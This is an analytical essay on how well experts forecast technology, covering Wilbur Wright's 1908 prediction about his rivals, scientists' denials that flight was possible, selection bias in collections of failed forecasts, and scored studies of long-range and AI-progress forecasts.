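Wilbur Wright also made a prediction about his rivals, which is documented in his letter to Octave Chanute of 1 January 1908 and so doesn't depend on anyone's memory. By then the Wrights had a practical aeroplane, had kept it largely out of sight, and were trying to sell it to governments. Chanute thought others were catching up, but Wilbur replied that he still held to his prediction that "an independent solution of the flying problem would require at least five years".

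Wright based his prediction on the designs. He saw little advance between the machine that Alberto Santos-Dumont, a Brazilian, built in France in 1906 and the French machines of 1907. He also correctly pointed out that two years had passed since Santos-Dumont and two Frenchmen made the badly mistaken prediction that France would surpass the Wrights within three months.

Twelve days after Wilbur wrote the letter, Henri Farman flew a circle of more than a kilometre near Paris. According to BJTonline's *5 Bad Past Predictions about Aviation*, this won him the Grand Prix d'Aviation as the first circular flight of that length, but the Wrights had already flown much longer circuits in Ohio. Their best flight of 1905 had covered 24 miles, nearly forty times as far, so Wilbur could fairly have answered that Farman had not yet solved the problem. That answer is harder to defend for Louis Blériot's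 flight across the English Channel in July 1909. Wilbur did not say when his five years started, but Blériot's flight fell within them whether they began in 1908 or as early as the French boasts of 1906.

Whether the forecast failed depends on how "independent" is read. Chanute lectured in Paris on the Wrights' gliders in April 1903, and that August he published photographs, scale drawings and structural details of the 1902 model in a French journal. Renstrom credits him with reviving European interest in aviation. The same journal printed the Wrights' French patent in January 1906. Kelly, in a passage reproduced by Dayton History Books, reports that French experimenters built copies of the 1902 glider from Chanute's description, though Kelly was a biographer working with Orville and was likely to emphasise that debt. By the time Blériot crossed the Channel, Wilbur had spent months flying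 in public in France.

On a strict reading, the forecast could hardly fail, because nobody in France after 1903 could have produced an independent solution. If designing and flying one's own machine counts as an independent solution, the forecast had failed by the summer of 1909. Wilbur seems to have expected imitation. In December 1907 he told Chanute that the brothers did not fear serious competition "until after we show our machine".

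Wilbur also had money at stake. In another letter to Chanute, written when the brothers were asking the French for a million francs, he worried that buyers who saw too much would think the machine easy to duplicate. The brothers' policy of secrecy made sense only if their rivals were years behind. He therefore had good reason to want his forecast to be true, though this doesn't make it insincere, since he was writing to a friend and not to a customer.

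Wilbur's letter may be better evidence for Yudkowsky's argument than the 1901 remark. It is dated and in Wilbur's own words, and nobody at the time knew more about flying than the Wrights. Yet on the looser reading, Wilbur predicted that his rivals would need at least five years, and they needed about a year and a half from the date of the letter. The letter does not help Ord, because Wilbur already had an aeroplane and so was not denying that aeroplanes were possible.

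### The scientists who denied flight

Ord calls the list of eminent scientists who thought flight impossible or decades away "staggering", and so well known that it is a cliché, but he gives no examples. Yudkowsky links to an unsourced list of quotations. Aird searched for the first and last quotations on it. The first appeared to be genuine, but he found the last only on other pages that repeated it as inspiration. He would not be surprised if the list really was staggering, or if much of it was apocryphal.

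Some of the denials can be traced to a document. Aviation Quotations gives these among others:

| Who | Where | What they denied |
|---|---|---|
| Joseph Le Conte, natural historian | *Popular Science Monthly*, November 1888 | A true flying machine is "physically impossible" |
| Lord Kelvin, physicist | Letter, 8 December 1896 | He has not "the smallest molecule of faith" in any aerial navigation except ballooning |
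| Simon Newcomb, astronomer | *McClure's*, September 1901 | Carrying even one man from place to place at will requires a new metal or a new force |
| George Melville, chief engineer of the US Navy | *North American Review*, December 1901 | There is no basis for hopes of commercial or military use |
| An anonymous writer | *New York Times*, 9 October 1903 | A machine that really flies might take one to ten million years |

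Kelvin's case shows how repetition can distort a quotation. BJTonline's list includes the sentence usually attributed to him, that heavier-than-air flying machines are impossible, with the year 1895 and no source. Aviation Quotations does not include it among its entries for the 1890s. In the letter, which declined an invitation to join the Aeronautical Society, Kelvin clearly did not believe in flying machines, but he offered no argument and did not call them impossible.

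Le Conte argued that no artificial flyer could weigh much more than fifty pounds, because no flying animal does and animals are far more effective machines than any that people can build. A machine with its fuel and engineer, he said, must weigh at least three hundred. He wrongly assumed that engineers could not build an engine more powerful than muscle. The engine the Wrights tested in 1903 produced more than fifteen horsepower.

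Newcomb is the strongest case for Ord, because he was eminent and kept repeating himself. Eight weeks before the first powered flight, he wrote that the pilot's weight "may well prove an insurmountable obstacle". In a 1906 book, published when the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, he declared that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces would carry men long distances through the air, and that this was as fully demonstrated as any physical fact could be. The *New York Times* piece is the funniest of the five, since Orville wrote in his diary that same day that the brothers had begun assembling the machine. But it is a journalist's joke and is weak evidence about expert judgement.

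The disbelief was widespread. Wilbur recalled that people used human flight as "the standard of impossibility", though he said this in a deposition for a lawsuit, quoted in the Smithsonian's *The Flight Forebears*. The story about the scientists was also circulating by 1912, when Brewer's obituary, *Wilbur Wright*, described men of science who tried to fly and then declared it unattainable.

None of the scientists in the table is known for building gliders. Chanute, who had built them, wrote in November 1903 that the Wrights' new machine was the most promising attempt yet. His optimism is not surprising, since people who think flight is impossible seldom take up gliding, but he was also much better informed than Newcomb. H. G. Wells, who was neither a glider builder nor an eminent scientist, wrote in 1901 that a successful aeroplane would very probably fly before 1950. Wilbur remembered giving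 his brother almost exactly the same date that year, but as the earliest likely date, whereas Wells meant it as the latest.

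## What selected examples can show, and what scored forecasts add

### Four failures from a pool of unknown size

Aird's second argument, about how Ord and Yudkowsky came by their examples, applies even if all four stories are clear-cut. In *Failures in technology forecasting*, he allows that they may not have searched for failures, but may have known many old forecasts and mentioned the ones that fitted. That would still produce a biased sample, though Aird stresses that he is calling the sample biased, not Ord and Yudkowsky.

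In a footnote he compares two extreme hypotheses, that experts' technology forecasts are right 99% of the time and that they are right 1% of the time. What we have observed, he says, is that people looking for expert mistakes managed to find four. He thinks this is almost as likely on the first hypothesis as on the second, and that four failures in four random draws would be a different matter. He gives no further figures, but an illustration with invented pool sizes makes the point clearer:

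| How the four failures came to light | Probability if experts are right 99% of the time | Probability if they are right 1% of the time | Likelihood ratio favouring the 1% view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four random draws, all failures | 1 in 100 million | 96% | About 96 million to 1 |
| A search through 1,000 forecasts | 99% | Almost 100% | About 1 to 1 |
| A search through 100 forecasts | 1.8% | Almost 100% | About 54 to 1 |

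Experts who are right 99% of the time make about ten mistakes in 1,000 forecasts, so someone looking for four will almost certainly find them. In 100 forecasts they make one mistake on average, and four would be surprising. How much selected failures prove therefore depends on how many forecasts the searchers had to choose from, which nobody knows. The pool of all expert forecasts about technology must be far larger than 1,000, which supports Aird's argument. The pool of eminent scientists' denials of inventions as important as the aeroplane could be much smaller, in which case the four failures would be stronger evidence.

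Even failures picked from a small pool of forecasts do little to distinguish between the hypotheses that people actually hold. For example, one person might think experts are right 90% of the time, and another that they are right half the time. If four forecasts were drawn at random and all had failed, that would favour the second hypothesis by 625 to 1. But someone searching just 100 forecasts for failures would have a better than 99% chance of finding four under either hypothesis, so the ratio would fall to about 1.

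The illustration also makes Ord and Yudkowsky's argument look stronger than it is by treating the forecasts as independent. Three of the four cases concern nuclear energy, and a blind spot shared by physicists could explain all three.

Aird also speculates that clear failures might be hard to find, since Ord, Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell all draw on the same few murky cases. He thinks this might be weak evidence, but that it's more likely the three influenced each other. Simon Newcomb's published denials of flight are a good reason to discount the speculation, since they are a clearer example than Wilbur Wright's private remark.

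### The replies about sampling

One commenter defended small samples with an example from Douglas Hubbard's book *How to Measure Anything*. If you have no idea whether a jelly baby weighs a tenth of a gram or a kilogram, weighing a single one tells you a great deal. Aird agreed, and edited his essay to say that representativeness matters more than size. The table's figure of 96 million to 1 supports both points, since four cases are plenty if they are random. Hubbard's jelly baby is drawn at random, but if someone had searched the factory for the heaviest one, you would learn how heavy they can get and very little about their usual weight. The commenter was surprised that anyone could confidently call a technology very far off when it was days or months away. Selected cases can support that conclusion because it concerns how wrong forecasts can be, rather than how wrong they usually are.

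Kokotajlo argued that even cherry-picked anecdotes are informative if they come from a small enough set. If there have been 100 important technological advances, and nuclear weapons and aeroplanes both took almost the whole world by surprise, then at least 2% of important advances did, regardless of how those two examples were chosen. Kokotajlo thought both might belong in the top 20, in which case the minimum for that group would be 10%. Aird said he would have put this in the essay if he had thought of it. He noted that the argument applies to the most important technologies, which are the ones everyone in the dispute cares about, although Ord and Yudkowsky sometimes write as if they meant technology in general.

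The argument gives a minimum for the past, and it carries over to AGI if AGI resembles the other items on the list. But Kokotajlo counts only technologies that arrived, while a track record of denials must also include those that experts dismissed and that never came. If experts had dismissed 1,000 technologies and only these two had arrived, the dismissals would have been right 99.8% of the time, and the same two failures could still be a tenth of the twenty most important advances in history. So Kokotajlo's figure is more useful to someone who already expects AGI and wonders whether it will come as a surprise than to someone who wants to know how much an expert's denial should reassure them.

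He also suggested a better sample, the list of sudden advances that AI Impacts had compiled by looking for sharp breaks in trends. These advances probably surprised people more than most do, but AI Impacts hadn't chosen them to make forecasters look bad. Aird liked the idea but expected it to be hard to do.

The objection that a critic can excuse nearly any failed forecast as not serious is also about selection, in this case the critic's. Suppose experts made 100 denials and 20 of them failed. If a critic excludes 15 of the failures as informal or badly worded, without examining the 80 successes in the same way, the failure rate drops from 20% to about 6%. Aird's checks run this risk because he examined only failures. Critics can avoid it by deciding what counts as a forecast before looking at how it turned out.

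In 2021 Yudkowsky restated his reading of the history in a way that depends less on denials. In an imaginary conversation with the roboticist Hans Moravec, he says that people foresaw aeroplanes and nuclear weapons but not that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. In his account, some people said two years beforehand that it would take fifty years, and others said decades too early that it was about to happen. Moravec himself was too early about AI. In 1988 he predicted to within about two years when supercomputers would reach ten trillion operations per second, but he expected them to bring human-level AI by around 2010.

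This version is more plausible, since Szilard and H. G. Wells both foresaw technologies they could not date. It also needs different evidence, because a list of failed denials contains only errors in one direction and cannot show that people misjudge dates in both directions.

### Scored collections of long-range forecasts

Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had complained before Aird that both sides of this debate argue from anecdotes, with optimists listing old forecasts that look prescient and pessimists listing ones that look foolish. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for a large set of forecasts made at least ten years ahead that somebody had checked for accuracy. He mainly found that very little can be learned from such sets, partly because many of the forecasts are too vague to grade. A forecast from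 1964 that a data storage facility with "wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991 could be true of different decades, depending on how many users count as wide. Forecasters seldom stated how confident they were, and often nobody planned to check whether they were right. There was usually no baseline for comparison, so a forecaster who predicted only obvious things would look skilled.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock's study of political experts avoids most of these faults. People sometimes cite it to claim that expert accuracy declines toward chance five years out. Muehlhauser found a smaller decline than he had assumed when he first heard that claim. This is some evidence against Yudkowsky's view that forecasts fail beyond a year or two, although Tetlock asked more about elections and economies than about inventions.

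Muehlhauser also commissioned a new study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins 2018), which collected 769 forecasts from 16 documents, most of them published between the 1960s and 1990, and could check 435 of them. A forecast succeeded if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 forecast of an event in 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. About 35% of the forecasts succeeded. Among technology forecasts, 47 out of 128 (37%) did. Only 10 of the 61 forecasts that relied on expert opinion succeeded, but nearly all of the 61 came from a single 1964 RAND study, so they are weak evidence about experts in general.

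The errors were about as likely to be early as late. This supports Yudkowsky's 2021 version but not the idea that forecasters are usually too pessimistic. Mullins also reported that every method beat an uninformed guess, but Muehlhauser did not find the study's model of guessing convincing.

These forecasts are not limited to denials, so a low success rate for them does not measure how often denials were wrong. If an expert predicted in 1967 that a technology would arrive by 2000 and it never came, anyone who had denied it was right. Muehlhauser quotes one denial from the collection as an example of a forecast too vague to judge. The 1983 forecast was that large corporate farms with absentee owners would not account for a significant number of farms by 2000.

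The best-known single source is *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations as very likely by the end of the century. *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser 2016) reports a 2002 assessment by Richard Albright, who had eight experts grade each item on a five-point scale. By their average ratings, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The highest-rated forecasts included the pervasive use of computers in business, and the lowest-rated included human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining.

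Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the items. Muehlhauser takes this as a forecast that at least 90% would come true, which would make them hugely overconfident. He makes the good argument that the book's next list, of 25 "less likely" innovations, gives odds as high as five to one in favour (83%), so Kahn and Wiener must have thought the first hundred items were more likely than that.

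Someone who had denied that each of the 100 innovations would happen would have been right about 55 times. That is a poor record for confident denials, but a real expert would have picked which ones to deny. The book also lists ten radical possibilities that Kahn and Wiener did not believe would happen by 2000, "or perhaps ever". That list, which Albright's 45% does not cover, is a more direct test of expert denials.

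### How much depends on the choice and the grading

Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, wanted forecasters whom nobody could accuse him of picking for their successes. As Karnofsky, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, explains, he searched online for the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction and took the names that came up. Arb Research then went through about a third of their non-fiction and graded the predictions it found. These are the shares that came true among predictions at least 30 years ahead, leaving out ambiguous ones:

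| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isaac Asimov | 44% (23 of 52) | 73% (11 of 15) | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Arthur C. Clarke | 47% (129 of 277) | 51% (85 of 167) | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Robert Heinlein | 32% (19 of 60) | 41% (14 of 34) | 6% (1 of 17) |

Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb usually filled in the writer's average. The graders also had to guess how difficult each prediction had been at the time. Karnofsky calls the record mediocre but far from hopeless, and admits there is no benchmark for a good one.

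The collection mixes denials with other forecasts and does not score them separately, but its examples show that some denials were bolder than others. Asimov correctly said in 1964 that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014, which was a bold forecast during the space race. Several of Heinlein's successes were denials of things that are probably impossible, such as time travel. A failure rate for denials would mean very little if it included many like Heinlein's.

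The blogger Dan Luu took his forecasters from Wikipedia's list of futurists and got far worse results. He scored Patrick Dixon at 10% accuracy, Ray Kurzweil at 7% and Michio Kaku at 3%. Kurzweil and his admirers claim 86%, but Luu got his 7% by regrading a list of predictions that one of those admirers had cited. Two other projects graded the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999. In Karnofsky's summary, true and false predictions were about equal for 2009, but false ones outnumbered true ones by almost three to one for 2019. Since different graders can give the same man 86% or 7% on the same list, a difference of ten or twenty points between two collections doesn't show who forecasts better.

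Luu gives one forecaster, the economist Bryan Caplan, a score of 100%. Caplan mostly made very conservative predictions and took the other side of other people's bad bets, so he was close to being a professional denier. But Luu chose him from memory as someone with a good record, so his success is a selected example, as Fermi's failure may be.

### A roboticist's dated denials

Rodney Brooks, who has worked in AI and robotics since 1976, has produced the closest thing to a scored set of confident denials. On 1 January 2018 he published a long list of predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and he has graded them every January since. In many of them, he predicted that something would happen "no earlier than" a given year, or not in his lifetime, meaning not before 2050. Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, judged that his predictions had held up pretty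 well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall. For example, he had predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027. Their share was below 8.5% in the first nine months of 2025, though critics had called him a pessimist.

Brooks's grading also shows why the complaint about excuses matters. He predicted that no driverless taxi service would carry passengers between arbitrary points in a major US city before 2032. Waymo was running such a service in five cities by 2025. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, written in mid-2026, Brooks says Waymo's cars are not truly driverless because remote staff can step in. Yet he counts the same kind of service when grading his prediction that fifty large cities would not have driverless taxis before 2028, which he expects to come true anyway. Under that looser definition, his 2032 prediction was wrong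 by about seven years.

Even so, most of his denials whose dates have passed seem to have been correct, which is a better record than one would expect from Ord's examples. But he is only one forecaster, and he scored his own predictions. Some of his denials also concerned unusually bold promises by company executives, which are easier to deny correctly than a technology that most experts expect.

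### Forecasts of AI progress

Recent AI forecasts come closest to what Aird asked for, because the organisers fixed the questions in advance and the forecasters gave numbers. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time of Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions had an answer. On AI, both groups had expected slower progress than occurred. These are the average probabilities they gave to what happened:

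| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Better language models raised all the scores together, so the four outcomes were not independent. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. As it is, the evidence is closer to one large miss than to four separate ones. It is still stronger than Fermi's ten per cent, because it comes from many people and 2.3% is much closer to ruling an outcome out.

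The same forecasters erred the other way on climate technology, expecting machines to capture far more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than they did. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tonnes and experts 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Across all the questions, individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that nothing would change. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that move slowly. Someone who always predicted no change would have done about as well as the experts over these few years, but would have missed the Olympiad gold.

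Forecasters in other AI contests mostly erred in the same direction. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), professional forecasters in a 2021 contest greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU. In the contest for 2023, forecasters underestimated progress again, and experts underestimated it even more. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters made the larger error, so it is unclear which group to trust more.

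People who already expected fast progress did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025, about a year ahead. The median forecast was very close on two of five benchmarks, too low on two others by 13 and 20 percentage points, and too high on one by 7. The median forecaster expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Public concern rose much less than expected. The forecasters were volunteers, and half thought machines would outperform people at every task by 2030, so their accuracy is weak evidence of how well sceptical experts forecast. The survey tested forecasts in general and included almost no denials.

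The 2022 tournament does include a forecast that comes close to denying that AGI will arrive soon, though nobody can score it yet. The question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The domain experts gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.
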